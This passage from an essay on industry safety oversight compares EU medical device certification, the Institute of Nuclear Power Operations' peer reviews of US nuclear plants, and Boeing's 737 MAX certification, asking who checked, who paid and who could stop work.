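The EU's stricter system for certifying medical devices was slow and expensive. Too few certifiers qualified at first, and doctors and manufacturers warned that useful devices would disappear from hospitals. In 2023 the EU let companies keep selling many older devices under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. In December 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the five-year limit on certificates and reducing routine checks.

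This easing is harder to criticise than Boeing's resistance to simulators, because children are also harmed when a heart device they need is no longer sold. But less frequent checks would be permanent, unlike extra time for certifiers to clear a backlog. Abolishing the time limit on certificates would also remove a fixed date on which a manufacturer has to prove again that its device meets the requirements.

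### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

American nuclear operators had an unusually strong commercial reason to check one another. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but executives feared that another one anywhere in the country would lead the public and the government to close every plant. An operator could therefore lose its business because of another operator's carelessness. Later that year the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

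The political scientist Joseph Rees told the story of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, looking for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the grade confidential.

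The grades have consequences inside the industry. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president told chief executives their plants' grades. An executive with a bad grade had to sit among people whose businesses the plant was endangering. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades to set premiums, so a poor one costs money. Chemical companies had a similar shared reputation after Bhopal, but in its first decade Responsible Care had no independent inspections and no comparable pressure.

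Peer pressure did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers had done little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the backing of the NRC, which alone could close a plant against its owner's wishes.

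The typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Over the same period, the industry's output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible to almost 90%. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the 1979 accident and every US operator joined INPO, which leaves no comparison group.

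Much of this work also served both safety and profit. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut, so an operator that prevents equipment failures makes more money. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse, and may have improved, after companies bought plants to run them for profit in competitive markets. This is better evidence for the business case than INPO's overall record, because she compared these plants with others that had not been sold.

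Safety and profit conflict when an operator has to shut a working reactor to look for a problem. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to close by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspections by INPO, the industry's own safety body, had not caught the corrosion. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to limit the owner's financial losses.

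Critics also object to the secrecy. In 1984 a group linked to the consumer organisation Public Citizen asked the NRC for INPO reports it held. The dispute lasted until 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. INPO argued that workers would stop admitting mistakes if their words might appear in a newspaper, which is plausible. But people who live near a reactor can't learn that its owner's competitors consider it badly run, so they have to trust the NRC to act on what INPO finds.

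Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. But in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

### What hindsight hides

Investigators start from a disaster, so they know which warnings turned out to matter. House staff received about 600,000 pages of records and could search them for anything about MCAS. The representative who asked about a single sensor in 2015 now looks prescient, but Boeing's engineers must have raised many other questions, most of which probably led nowhere. We can't tell whether the company handled warnings badly in general without knowing how it handled those too. The House committee did mention some better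 decisions. In May 2017, for example, Boeing stopped all MAX flights for several days because some engine parts might have been defective.

Relying on inquiries also biases judgments about delegating certification to manufacturers' employees, because nobody holds an inquiry into a crash that one of those employees prevented. Such employees had helped to certify the aircraft that American airlines flew, and those airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years when the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported. Rees's book has the opposite bias, because he set out to explain a programme that looked like a success.

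Some of the evidence against Boeing does not depend on hindsight. Its test pilot used the word "catastrophic" six years before the first crash, and its employees wrote at the time that they were worried about the cost of training. The MAX case is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure can weaken a particular check, though not of how often this happens.

### Who checked, who paid and who could say no

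| | Boeing 737 MAX | European implants before 2017 | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Boeing employees representing the FAA, and FAA staff | A certifier that the manufacturer chose | INPO and the NRC |
| Who paid the checker | Boeing paid its employees, taxpayers mostly paid the FAA | The manufacturer | Operators together, through INPO dues and NRC fees |
| Who could stop work | Boeing's managers and the FAA | The certifier, by withholding a certificate, and national authorities | The plant's owner and the NRC |
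| Who bore the cost of failure | Passengers and crews, then Boeing and the airlines | Patients and health services, then the manufacturer | The owner, other operators and, in a large accident, the public |

Nuclear operators pay for almost all of their own oversight, yet it is probably the strongest of the three systems. They can't switch to a more lenient regulator, and no single company provides most of the funding for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By contrast, a device maker could look for another certifier, and Boeing decided the pay and careers of the employees who represented the FAA. As in the Gujarat audits, the danger came less from industry funding than from one company's power over the people checking it.

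The power to stop work also mattered more than the quality of the inspection. Boeing's representatives noticed the single sensor, and INPO noticed that Peach Bottom's managers were failing, but neither could act on the problem without someone else's agreement. The NRC eventually intervened at Peach Bottom, though Boeing's representatives never told the FAA about the sensor.

A large potential loss was not enough to make a company careful. The crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than it could have lost under the Southwest contract. But Boeing was certain to owe Southwest the discount if the FAA required simulator training, while a crash seemed remote to managers who did not know how MCAS worked. PIP had even less to lose from a disaster, because it could not lose more than it owned, and most of its victims could not recover their losses from a bankrupt company.

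US law deals with this problem for reactors by making operators share the cost of major accidents. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owner of every other reactor must contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. This gives operators a direct financial reason to care about badly run plants elsewhere in the country. But the law also caps the industry's total liability at roughly $16 billion, so the companies would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents.
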